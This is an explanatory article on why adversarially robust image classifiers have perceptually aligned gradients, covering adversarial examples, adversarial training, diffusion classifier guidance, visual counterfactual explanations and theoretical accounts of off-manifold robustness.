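# Perceptually aligned gradients of robust classifiers and their use in diffusion-guided visualization

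## What are classifier gradients, adversarial noise and classifier guidance?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "horse" or "zebra". For any picture and class, the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises that class's probability fastest. In most classifiers, the gradient looks like television static. In classifiers that have learned to resist deliberate manipulation, gradients tend to be perceptually aligned, meaning that they follow edges and other features people can see. Changing the picture far enough along such a gradient often turns it into a recognisable example of the class.

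The difference matters to anyone who wants to see what a classifier responds to. One way to see this is to use the classifier's gradient to guide a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. The diffusion model keeps the picture realistic while the gradient moves it towards a class. How much a person can learn from the result depends largely on that gradient.

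### Input gradients and adversarial examples

Let $x$ be the image, written as one long list of pixel values, and let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$. The input gradient is

$$g(x)=\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x).$$

The gradient $g(x)$ has one entry per pixel value, or 150,528 entries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each entry is the rate at which the log-probability of $y$ changes as that pixel value increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes all the entries in one pass. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes. Following the gradient means replacing $x$ with $x+\eta\,g(x)$ for some small step size $\eta$, recomputing the gradient at the new image, and repeating until the probability of $y$ is high.

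With an ordinary classifier the usual result is an adversarial example: an image that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different answer from the classifier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made such images in a single step. They took the loss $L$, which is minus the log-probability of the correct class, and moved every pixel value by the same tiny amount $r$ in whichever direction raised the loss:

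$$\tilde x = x + r\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

With $r=0.007$, roughly the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record, this was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time. Their picture of a panda that the network labels a gibbon after the change became a standard illustration, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it. To get a particular wrong answer $t$, an attacker instead steps along the sign of $\nabla_x \log p(t\mid x)$.

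In general, a perturbation $\delta$ is adversarial for an image with correct class $c^*$ if

$$\arg\max_{c}\,p(c\mid x+\delta)\neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|\le r,$$

where the radius $r$ is small enough that people see no difference in content. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, the customary limit is 8/255 of the brightness range for each pixel value. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use this definition and judge the problem still unsolved after more than a decade, with networks nowhere near as robust as human vision.

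Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using a linear classifier with score $w^\top x$, $n$ pixel values and weights of average size $m$. Moving every pixel value by $r$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $rmn$. If $r=0.007$, $n=150{,}528$ and every weight has size 0.01 (a figure invented for this example), the score rises by about 10.5, which multiplies the odds of a yes-or-no classifier by more than 30,000. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.03, because the positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Real networks are nonlinear, but they behave linearly enough over such short distances for the attack to work.

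The effect of following a classifier's gradient depends on how the classifier was trained. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) followed the gradients of ordinary classifiers and of classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, changing the image much more than an attacker would. On animal photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, they allowed changes of up to 40 in Euclidean distance, compared with 1 during training. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, a change of 40 shifts each pixel value by about a tenth of the full brightness range, so the changes are easy to see. The results looked like the original photograph with added noise for the ordinary classifiers, but often like a different animal for the resistant ones.

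### Adversarial training and the data manifold

The standard way to make a classifier resistant is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack. For each training image, it asks for the perturbation within radius $r$ that gives the network the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image under its correct label. Finding the exact worst case is out of reach for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This takes several small steps along the sign of the loss gradient and moves the image back inside the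 permitted radius whenever a step leaves it:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^k+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y))\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ is the projection back into it. After each update of the weights the attack starts afresh, because the old perturbations may no longer fool the new network. The best CIFAR-10 network of 2017 kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried. A network from 2023 that Salvatore and colleagues examined keeps 71%.

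This protection lowers accuracy on normal images. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) compared several ImageNet classifiers, and the robust one had 57.9% accuracy while the best ordinary one had 87.8%. The ordinary network also had fourteen times as many parameters, so robustness may not explain the whole gap, but Tsipras and colleagues also saw accuracy fall when they trained on full datasets against stronger attacks. A method that can explain only robust classifiers therefore leaves out the most accurate ones. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) set out to remove this restriction.

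The term "perceptually aligned gradients" describes a property of robust classifiers. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) explain in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* that changing an image to maximise a class's probability under a robust classifier produces meaningful features of that class, while doing the same with a non-robust classifier produces imperceptible, meaningless changes. Alignment depends on what people recognise, and it comes in degrees. In a hard test, Salvatore and colleagues started from random pixels and followed the gradient until the classifier was more than 90% confident. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network produced noise for all ten classes, as did a moderately robust one with 43% accuracy under attack. A network with 71% accuracy under attack produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, but for most classes even the most robust networks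 produced images that look like noise. Starting from a real photograph is easier because most of the picture is already there.

Researchers often describe the difference in terms of the data manifold, the thin set of pixel combinations that natural images occupy. Almost every way of filling in 150,528 pixel values gives static. Photographs of a given class vary in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting and background. A change that stays on the manifold turns one plausible photograph into another, while an off-manifold change adds something that no natural image contains. Salvatore and colleagues measured how many directions account for most of the variation in a set of images. They found about 20 for natural images of one ImageNet class, and over 130,000 for the images that an ordinary ResNet-50, a common classifier, confidently assigns to one class. Nearly all of the images that such a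 network assigns to a class would therefore be unrecognizable as that class to a person. Robust gradients lie closer to the manifold, which is why *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to measure distance between images.

### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model also keeps images near the manifold, by a different route. It learns to reverse a process that destroys images with noise. The forward process needs no learning: starting from a clean image $x_0$, each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise,

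$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

with a fixed schedule of small variances $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_T$. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so one can jump to any step directly. With $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ the product of all the $\alpha$s up to step $t$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon.$$

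By the last step, often the thousandth, almost nothing of the original remains.

The reverse process is the part that the model learns. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ sees a noisy image and its noise level and predicts the noise, and training minimises the squared error of that prediction. From the predicted noise follows a slightly cleaner image, drawn from a Gaussian with mean

$$\mu_\theta(x_t)=\frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}-\frac{\beta_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}$$

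and a small covariance $\Sigma$. To generate a picture, one starts with pure noise $x_T$ and repeats this step down to $x_0$. An unconditional model, which has no information about classes, produces a picture of anything that its training data contained.

### Classifier guidance

Classifier guidance makes such a model produce a chosen class. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, applied it to ImageNet at scale. It starts from Bayes' rule, which for a noisy image $x_t$ and a class $y$ reads $p(x_t\mid y)=p(x_t)\,p(y\mid x_t)/p(y)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients removes $p(y)$, which does not depend on the image:

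$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

The first term on the right is the unconditional score, which points towards more probable images. The diffusion model already supplies it as $-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The second term is the classifier's input gradient.

To turn this into a sampling rule, apply Bayes' rule to a single reverse step:

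$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)\;\propto\; p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\;p(y\mid x_{t-1}).$$

The first factor is the Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For the second, replace $\log p(y\mid x_{t-1})$ with its straight-line approximation around $\mu$, which is a constant plus $(x_{t-1}-\mu)^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient there. The logarithm of the product is then, up to constants,

$$-\tfrac12(x_{t-1}-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_{t-1}-\mu)+(x_{t-1}-\mu)^\top g,$$

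and completing the square gives

$$-\tfrac12(x_{t-1}-\mu-\Sigma g)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_{t-1}-\mu-\Sigma g).$$

This is the same Gaussian with its mean moved by $\Sigma g$. Dhariwal and Nichol's algorithm takes the gradient at the current image $x_t$ and multiplies it by an adjustable scale $s$, so that the shifted mean is

$$\mu_\theta(x_t)+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

The derivation assumes that the classifier's log-probability is nearly linear over the width of one step. Small steps make this more likely to hold, but it also depends on the classifier.

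In theory $s=1$ is correct. A larger value amounts to replacing $p(y\mid x_t)$ with $p(y\mid x_t)^s$, which concentrates the samples where the classifier is most confident and makes them less varied. But in the original experiments, Dhariwal and Nichol had to use $s>1$ with their unconditional ImageNet model. At $s=1$ their classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50% on the finished pictures, yet the pictures did not look like that class. At $s=10$ the samples for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" looked much more like corgis.

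Many image generators use classifier-free guidance, which doesn't use a classifier's gradient. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) steers generation by mixing the scores of a conditional and an unconditional diffusion model.

### The denoised estimate

The guidance formula needs $p(y\mid x_t)$, the probability that the classifier assigns to class $y$ given the noisy image $x_t$. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noisy images to provide it. That does not help someone who wants to explain an existing classifier, which has normally been trained only on clean images. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier trained on clean synthetic pictures of four kinds of sports ball. The classifier got 99.2% of clean pictures right but only 26.65% of noisy ones, where guessing would give about 25%. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*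 (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found that a similar classifier's accuracy on photographs of faces fell to chance before a quarter of the noise steps had passed. Over most of the process, the classifier's gradient therefore has little to do with the class.

The usual remedy is to give the classifier a denoised estimate in place of the noisy image. Solving the forward formula for $x_0$, with the network's predicted noise in place of the true noise, gives

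$$\hat x_0(x_t)=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

and the guidance term becomes $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid\hat x_0(x_t))$. The classifier now sees something closer to the images it knows, and the estimate should improve as the noise recedes. The price is memory and time, since backpropagation has to run through the diffusion model as well as the classifier at every step. The estimate removes the mismatch in noise level, but it does not make an ordinary classifier's gradient readable.

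### Visual counterfactual explanations

A visual counterfactual explanation is an edited image that shows what would have to be different for a classifier to give another answer. In one example from Augustin and colleagues, a photograph of a chimpanzee is changed until an ordinary classifier assigns "orangutan" a probability of 0.99, while the photograph's overall structure stays the same. They set three requirements for these explanations. Validity means that the classifier being explained gives the chosen class a high probability. Realism means that the result looks like a natural image. Closeness means that the edit makes the smallest meaningful change needed, for instance altering the animal but not the background.

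An adversarial example can easily pass for a valid and close counterfactual, at least if closeness is measured by pixel distance, but it shows no meaningful feature of the new class. Väth and colleagues distinguish the two by what the image really contains. A counterfactual should really belong to the target class, whereas an adversarial example only fools the classifier. Because people cannot inspect thousands of images, the researchers use other classifiers trained on the same data as a proxy for human judges, one they call cheap and imperfect.

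To keep the edit close to the original photograph, Augustin and colleagues add noise only up to the halfway step, $x_{T/2}$, where the rough layout survives, instead of starting from pure noise. They then denoise under guidance, with an extra term that penalises distance from the original.

When generation starts from pure noise, there is no original image to stay close to, and the finished picture shows what the classifier associates with a class in general. Replacing $\log p(y\mid x)$ with the activation of a single unit inside the network gives a picture of what that unit responds to. A counterfactual is easier to check because one can compare it with the original photograph. Most of the evidence on robust gradients in guided visualization concerns counterfactuals.

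### Two meanings of "robust"

Papers in this literature use "robust" in two senses, so readers can easily mistake a result about random noise for one about adversarial examples. In *GradCheck* and the 2025 paper on non-robust classifiers, a "robust" classifier is one trained on images with the random noise of the diffusion process. *GradCheck* calls this training "a special type of adversarial training". Kawar and colleagues call the same sort of classifier "vanilla" and use "robust" only for classifiers trained against attacks.

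Goodfellow and colleagues had already compared training on random noise with adversarial training. On handwritten digits, a network trained with neither misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Because of the cancellation described above, random noise almost never points in the direction that causes errors, so a network can learn to ignore it and remain just as vulnerable to adversarial examples. A classifier trained only on random noise is therefore best called noise-trained rather than robust. Classifiers that are robust to adversarial examples are still used as guides. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), for example, trains its guiding classifier with projected gradient descent attacks.

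### The problem for visualization

The input gradient is the direction of steepest ascent, meaning that it raises the log-probability more than any other small change of the same Euclidean length. This definition doesn't favour changes that a natural image could undergo. If the manifold of natural images near a photograph were a flat sheet of 20 dimensions in a space of 150,528, a random direction would have on average only about 1/7,500 of its squared length along the sheet. A trained classifier's gradient is not random, but ordinary training measures the loss only on natural images and leaves the network's behaviour elsewhere largely unchecked. Classifier guidance adds this gradient to the picture at every step, even though people often cannot interpret it.

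## Why do robust classifiers have gradients that people can read?

Adversarial training only lowers the loss on slightly altered images and has no term that rewards readable gradients. Researchers noticed the readable gradients as a side effect in 2018, and a detailed explanation followed in 2023. According to that explanation, a robust classifier hardly responds to changes that move an image off the data manifold, so its gradient consists mostly of changes that natural images can undergo.

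### The discovery

Tsipras and colleagues first computed the gradient of the loss for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet photographs, and displayed it as a picture after clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. The pictures from ordinary networks had no visible pattern, while those from adversarially trained networks followed edges. Ross and Doshi-Velez had found something similar on digits and letters, using a penalty on the size of the gradient instead of adversarial training.

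Following the gradients over long distances produced the recognisable animals described above. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues allowed changes of 4.7 in Euclidean distance, fifteen times the training radius. They called these experiments "only exploratory". Their short explanation was that people do not notice tiny pixel changes, so a classifier trained to ignore them should rely on features closer to the ones people use. This explains why the classifier stops using imperceptible features, but not why the remaining features look recognisable. A classifier could ignore tiny changes and still respond to large blotches that resemble nothing.

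Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this effect to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images and sampled a blurry starting image from it. They then took 60 gradient steps towards the class, staying within a distance of 40 from the starting image. They used only a robust ResNet-50, with no generative model. With small variations, the same procedure filled in missing patches, sharpened low-resolution images and turned sketches of animals into images resembling photographs.

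The robust classifier's ImageNet pictures scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading generator of the time, on one standard measure of quality and worse on another. The Inception Score, which is high when another classifier labels the pictures confidently and the labels vary, was 259.0 for the robust classifier and 233.1 for BigGAN. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, was 36.0 for the robust classifier and 7.4 for BigGAN, and lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explained the discrepancy by noting that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. A second classifier's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a picture made this way looks right.

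The classifier behind these pictures was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so readable gradients do not require an especially good classifier. They also don't guarantee that a classifier has learned the right features. One network was trained only to tell horses from zebras and to resist changes capped at a set amount for each pixel value. It seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and its edits from zebra to horse failed as a result.

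### The same effect without adversarial training

Since all of these networks had gone through adversarial training, the effect might have been a peculiarity of that method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, a different way to make a classifier robust. It takes a base network $f$ and averages its output over many noisy copies of the image:

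$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

The average cannot change quickly, which leads to a guarantee. If the two most probable classes have averaged probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, no change to the image shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_1=0.99$ and $p_2=0.01$, the guaranteed radius is about 1.16.

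In the main experiments, the base network was trained with noise but not adversarially. Kaur and colleagues took 300 gradient steps on ImageNet photographs, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. With an ordinary network, the photographs just became grainy. With the smoothed network, they gained recognisable features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network. Smoothing an adversarially trained base network gave pictures of about the same quality.

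With noise of $\sigma=0.25$, the procedure tended to scatter features of the class across the picture, while with $\sigma=1$ it tended to produce one coherent object. Even at $\sigma=0.5$, the noise added to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a typical length of 194, more than 160 times the radius guaranteed in the example above. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that noise no larger than the attack gives almost no protection.

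### The gradient of a perfect classifier

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, begin their explanation with an ideal, the Bayes-optimal classifier. It outputs the true probability of each class given the image, as one could calculate it from complete knowledge of how images and labels occur. Rearranging the Bayes' rule formula behind classifier guidance gives its input gradient:

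$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla_x\log p(x).$$

Both terms on the right are the kind of score that diffusion models learn. The first points towards more probable images of class $y$, and the second towards more probable images of any class. Their difference is the direction that makes the image more like $y$ in particular.

The second score is itself an average of the class scores, weighted by the probabilities of the classes:

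$$\nabla_x\log p(x)=\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid j).$$

Suppose there are only two classes, horse and zebra, with scores $s_h$ and $s_z$, and a photograph has a 90% probability of being a horse. The gradient for "zebra" is then $s_z-(0.9\,s_h+0.1\,s_z)=0.9\,(s_z-s_h)$. Whatever the two scores have in common cancels, so if horses and zebras stand on the same kinds of grass, the gradient shows stripes but not grass.

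Srinivas and colleagues generalise this cancellation. They suppose that a mask can split each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of the class. The distractor contributes the same vector $d$ to every class score, so its contribution to the gradient is $d-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,d=0$. The gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier therefore lies on what they call the signal manifold, the part of the data manifold that distinguishes the classes. They hypothesise that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on this manifold.

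The split between signal and distractor does not always exist. In a dataset that mixes ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space, the background is strong evidence of the class, so no region of the image is a pure distractor, and even a perfect classifier's gradient would not single out the object.

### Off-manifold robustness

A trained network is not Bayes-optimal, and its gradient also depends on how its output changes just off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues measure this with two ratios. Let $f$ be the network's output for one class, and let $P_x$ be the projection onto the tangent space, the flat sheet that touches the manifold at the image $x$. For random noise $u$, the off-manifold part is $u_{\text{off}}=(I-P_x)u$. The network is $\rho_1$-off-manifold robust if

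$$\frac{\mathbb E\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb E\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}\le\rho_1,$$

so a small $\rho_1$ means that little of its response to noise comes from off-manifold directions. Its gradients are $\rho_2$-on-manifold aligned if

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\le\rho_2,$$

so a small $\rho_2$ means that little of the gradient points off the manifold.

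The two ratios are equal in the limit of vanishingly small Gaussian noise. A tiny change $u$ alters the output by $\nabla f(x)^\top u$, whose mean square is the noise variance times $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. With only off-manifold noise, the mean square is the variance times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing this by the first mean square gives the second ratio. The theorem is thus close to a restatement, and the explanation depends mainly on why robust training should make the ratio small.

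Suppose that images have two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that $x_2=0$ in every natural image, so the manifold is a line. Images of class A have $x_1=1$ and images of class B have $x_1=-1$. A linear classifier with weights $(1,5)$ computes $x_1+5x_2$ and predicts A if the result is positive. It classifies every natural image correctly. Ordinary training never changes the 5, because the update to a weight is proportional to the pixel it multiplies, and $x_2$ is always 0.

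*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) derives the shortest change that takes an image $x$ to the boundary of a linear classifier, along with its length, $|w^\top x+b|/\|w\|$. For the image $(1,0)$, the change is about $(-0.038,-0.192)$ and its length is $1/\sqrt{26}\approx0.196$. Of the squared length, 25/26, or 96%, lies off the line, in the pixel that never varies in natural images. The gradient $(1,5)$ has the same proportions, so following it would also mostly alter that pixel.

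If we now train the classifier adversarially with radius 0.25, the worst perturbation lowers the correct class's score by $0.25\,\|w\|$. The score of $(1,0)$ under attack is then $1-0.25\sqrt{26}\approx-0.27$, so the classifier gets it wrong. Shrinking the second weight raises this score without changing the scores of natural images, so training drives that weight to zero. With weights $(1,0)$, the score under attack is 0.75. The gradient now lies along the line, and flipping the answer requires changing $x_1$ by 1.

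Ordinary training could in principle reach nearly the same result by enlarging the first weight until the 5 hardly matters. But with the usual logistic loss and a step size of 1, it would take about 30,000 updates before a flip needed a change of length 0.9. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) similarly argues that a network trained to convergence would be robust, but that training converges too slowly in off-manifold directions to get there. It also considers a harder case, in which the classes overlap on the manifold and only an off-manifold feature separates them, so a classifier that ignored that feature would lose accuracy.

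Srinivas and colleagues argue that the two-weight pattern carries over to deep networks. A penalty on the squared gradient is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Shrinking the on-manifold part conflicts with the classification loss, because a network must respond to differences between natural images to tell classes apart. The off-manifold part should shrink first because it has no such conflict. They acknowledge that this is not a rigorous proof. *MAGIC* (2022) credits Kim and colleagues with an earlier, related conjecture that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the image manifold.

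*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for a simpler case, two-layer networks that separate two classes and are trained with an objective closely related to adversarial training. In the limit, as the data and network width grow and the radius shrinks, training selects, among the classifiers with the lowest possible loss, one that minimises the average size of the gradient plus a measure of complexity. In the two-pixel example, all classifiers with weights $(1,w_2)$ agree on the line, and $(1,0)$ has the smallest gradient.

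If the attack limits the change to each pixel value separately, the gradient's relevant size is the sum of its entries' absolute values, and minimising that sum tends to set many entries to zero. The result explains why robust gradients are sparse, but a sparse picture need not be recognisable. The proof also assumes that data occur everywhere in the image space, which rules out the thin manifold that Srinivas and colleagues' account depends on.

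### Too little, suitable and excessive robustness

To test their account, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, Gaussian noise or adversarial training, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to get a 128-dimensional estimate of the tangent space at each image. They then added random perturbations of equal size on and off the manifold and measured how much the output changed.

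Networks with little or no regularisation responded more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones, which Srinivas and colleagues call weak robustness. With stronger regularisation, the off-manifold response fell steadily while the on-manifold response stayed roughly constant. These "Bayes-aligned" networks were still accurate and had the most readable gradients. Even stronger regularisation made the networks insensitive to on-manifold changes as well, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients of these excessively robust networks became less readable. The pattern was the same for all three training methods.

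Researchers quantified the readability of each network's gradient by comparing it with the score from a diffusion model. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares images using the activations of an older classifier, AlexNet. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. The same pattern appeared on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

In a further experiment, Srinivas and colleagues tested the signal and the distractor separately. They placed a letter "A", the distractor, above or below each handwritten digit, so that the letter carried no information about the class. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

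Later work has adopted the account, including *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* and *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026).

### Training for readable gradients directly

If off-manifold sensitivity causes both unreadable gradients and adversarial examples, then correcting the gradients should also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this converse. They trained classifiers only on unaltered images and added a second term to the loss, which penalises the angle between the network's gradient for each class and a model gradient $g(x,y)$:

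$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_{y}\big(1-\cos(\nabla_x f_y(x),\,g(x,y))\big).$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Ganz and colleagues got the best model gradients from the Bayes-optimal identity, by subtracting a diffusion model's unconditional score from its conditional score at a medium noise level. They also tried much cruder choices. The crudest uses one arbitrary training picture to represent each class and sets $g(x,y)$ to that picture minus the current image.

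The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, both on unaltered images and under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The Euclidean attack can move the image a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, and the per-pixel attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Network | Training | Unaltered | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
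| ResNet-18 | Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Gradients from diffusion scores | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, per-pixel | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Vision transformer | Gradients from diffusion scores | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial, Euclidean | 72.8 | 43.0 | 8.1 |
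| Vision transformer | Adversarial, per-pixel | 62.2 | 42.8 | 24.6 |

Training on gradients from diffusion scores took ResNet-18 from no robustness to nearly the level of adversarial training, but considerably lowered its ordinary accuracy. For the vision transformer, a newer type of network that needs more data, the same method did better than Euclidean adversarial training on all three measures, and better than per-pixel adversarial training except under the per-pixel attack. Increasing $\lambda$ made the gradients more readable and the networks more robust. The penalty also helped when combined with adversarial training. With TRADES, one variant, it raised accuracy under the Euclidean attack from 57.4% to 62.7%.

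The row for one picture per class complicates the interpretation. Training gradients to always point towards the same photograph of a horse brought most of the gain under the Euclidean attack, although a person would not make a deer more horse-like that way. This is probably because the difference between two photographs contains little noise, so any target of this sort suppresses the off-manifold part of the gradient. If so, the experiment supports the off-manifold explanation more directly than it supports the idea that human-like features make a classifier robust.

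Learning to generate images does not seem to be enough for robustness either. A joint energy-based model is a classifier trained to generate images as well as classify them. Its outputs also give each image an energy, which is higher for less probable images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Diao and Hong, 2025) reports that these models are far less robust than adversarially trained networks. Diao and Hong found that the models have a smaller energy difference between natural and generated images, whereas adversarial training reduces the difference between natural and adversarial images. They combine both kinds of training to get the benefits of each.

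### What "perceptual alignment" measures

Most claims about readable gradients rest on researchers looking at pictures. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed this out and called for formal tests with people. Three years later, Ganz and colleagues still described the property as qualitative and lacking a metric, partly because many different changes can make an image look more like a given class.

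The LPIPS comparison by Srinivas and colleagues is a step towards a metric, but it does not directly test the Bayes-optimal identity. The identity involves a difference of two scores, whereas they compared the network's gradients with a single score. They also used gradients of the logits, the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes all these gradients but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A close match therefore suggests that the network has learned something about what images look like in general, which correct classification alone would not require.

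The noise level raises another difficulty. Before making the comparison, Srinivas and colleagues chose the level at which the diffusion score looked best. Ganz and colleagues found that at low noise the conditional and unconditional scores are almost identical, and viewers can't interpret the difference between them. The readable gradient seems to belong to an ideal classifier of fairly noisy images rather than clean ones. It remains unexplained why adversarial training with a small radius should lead a network towards that gradient.

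*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) trained eleven joint energy-based models and compared them with people on six benchmarks, including judgements of similarity and gloss and the choice between shape and texture. The models had the same architecture and training data and differed only in a weight $\alpha$, which ranged from 0 (pure classification) to 1 (pure generation). On every benchmark, the best match to people came at an intermediate $\alpha$, between about 0.3 and 0.8.

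The benchmark closest to gradient pictures compared the models' maps of important regions with maps of where people had clicked on the parts of a photograph that helped them recognise the object. The models' maps were diffuse at $\alpha=0$ and agreed best with the clicks at $\alpha=0.3$. This measures whether a model relies on the same places as people do, not whether following its gradient adds a recognisable feature. The experiment also did not vary adversarial training. Still, the result makes it plausible that combining classification with some knowledge of what images look like brings a model closer to human vision.

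Even a gradient that lies exactly on the manifold may be unreadable. Tsipras and colleagues constructed data in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, while thousands of others are each weakly correlated with it. With 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.03 and with a standard deviation of 1, their average identifies the class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who moves each of them by 0.06 can make the average indicate the wrong class. Any classifier with 99% accuracy on such data, including the Bayes-optimal one, has at most 19% accuracy under this attack.

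This is consistent with the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues, which concerns only the off-manifold share of a classifier's response. The faint features vary freely in the artificial data, so an attacker who changes them stays on the manifold. But it means that a perfect classifier can depend on predictive features that people cannot see. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim and colleagues (2019) warned that whether a gradient is meaningful to people and whether it accurately describes the network may be entirely different questions.

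Finally, the theorem applies only to vanishingly small changes to natural images. The pictures that made robust gradients famous come from dozens or hundreds of steps over long distances, and the theorem does not guarantee that the gradient stays readable along the way. In Salvatore and colleagues' random-pixel test, even very robust networks gave recognisable pictures only for the classes to which they assign the lowest-dimensional sets of images. For the remaining classes, the sets still contain vast numbers of images that no person would accept as members of the class, and following the gradient from a starting point far from any photograph can lead to one of them.

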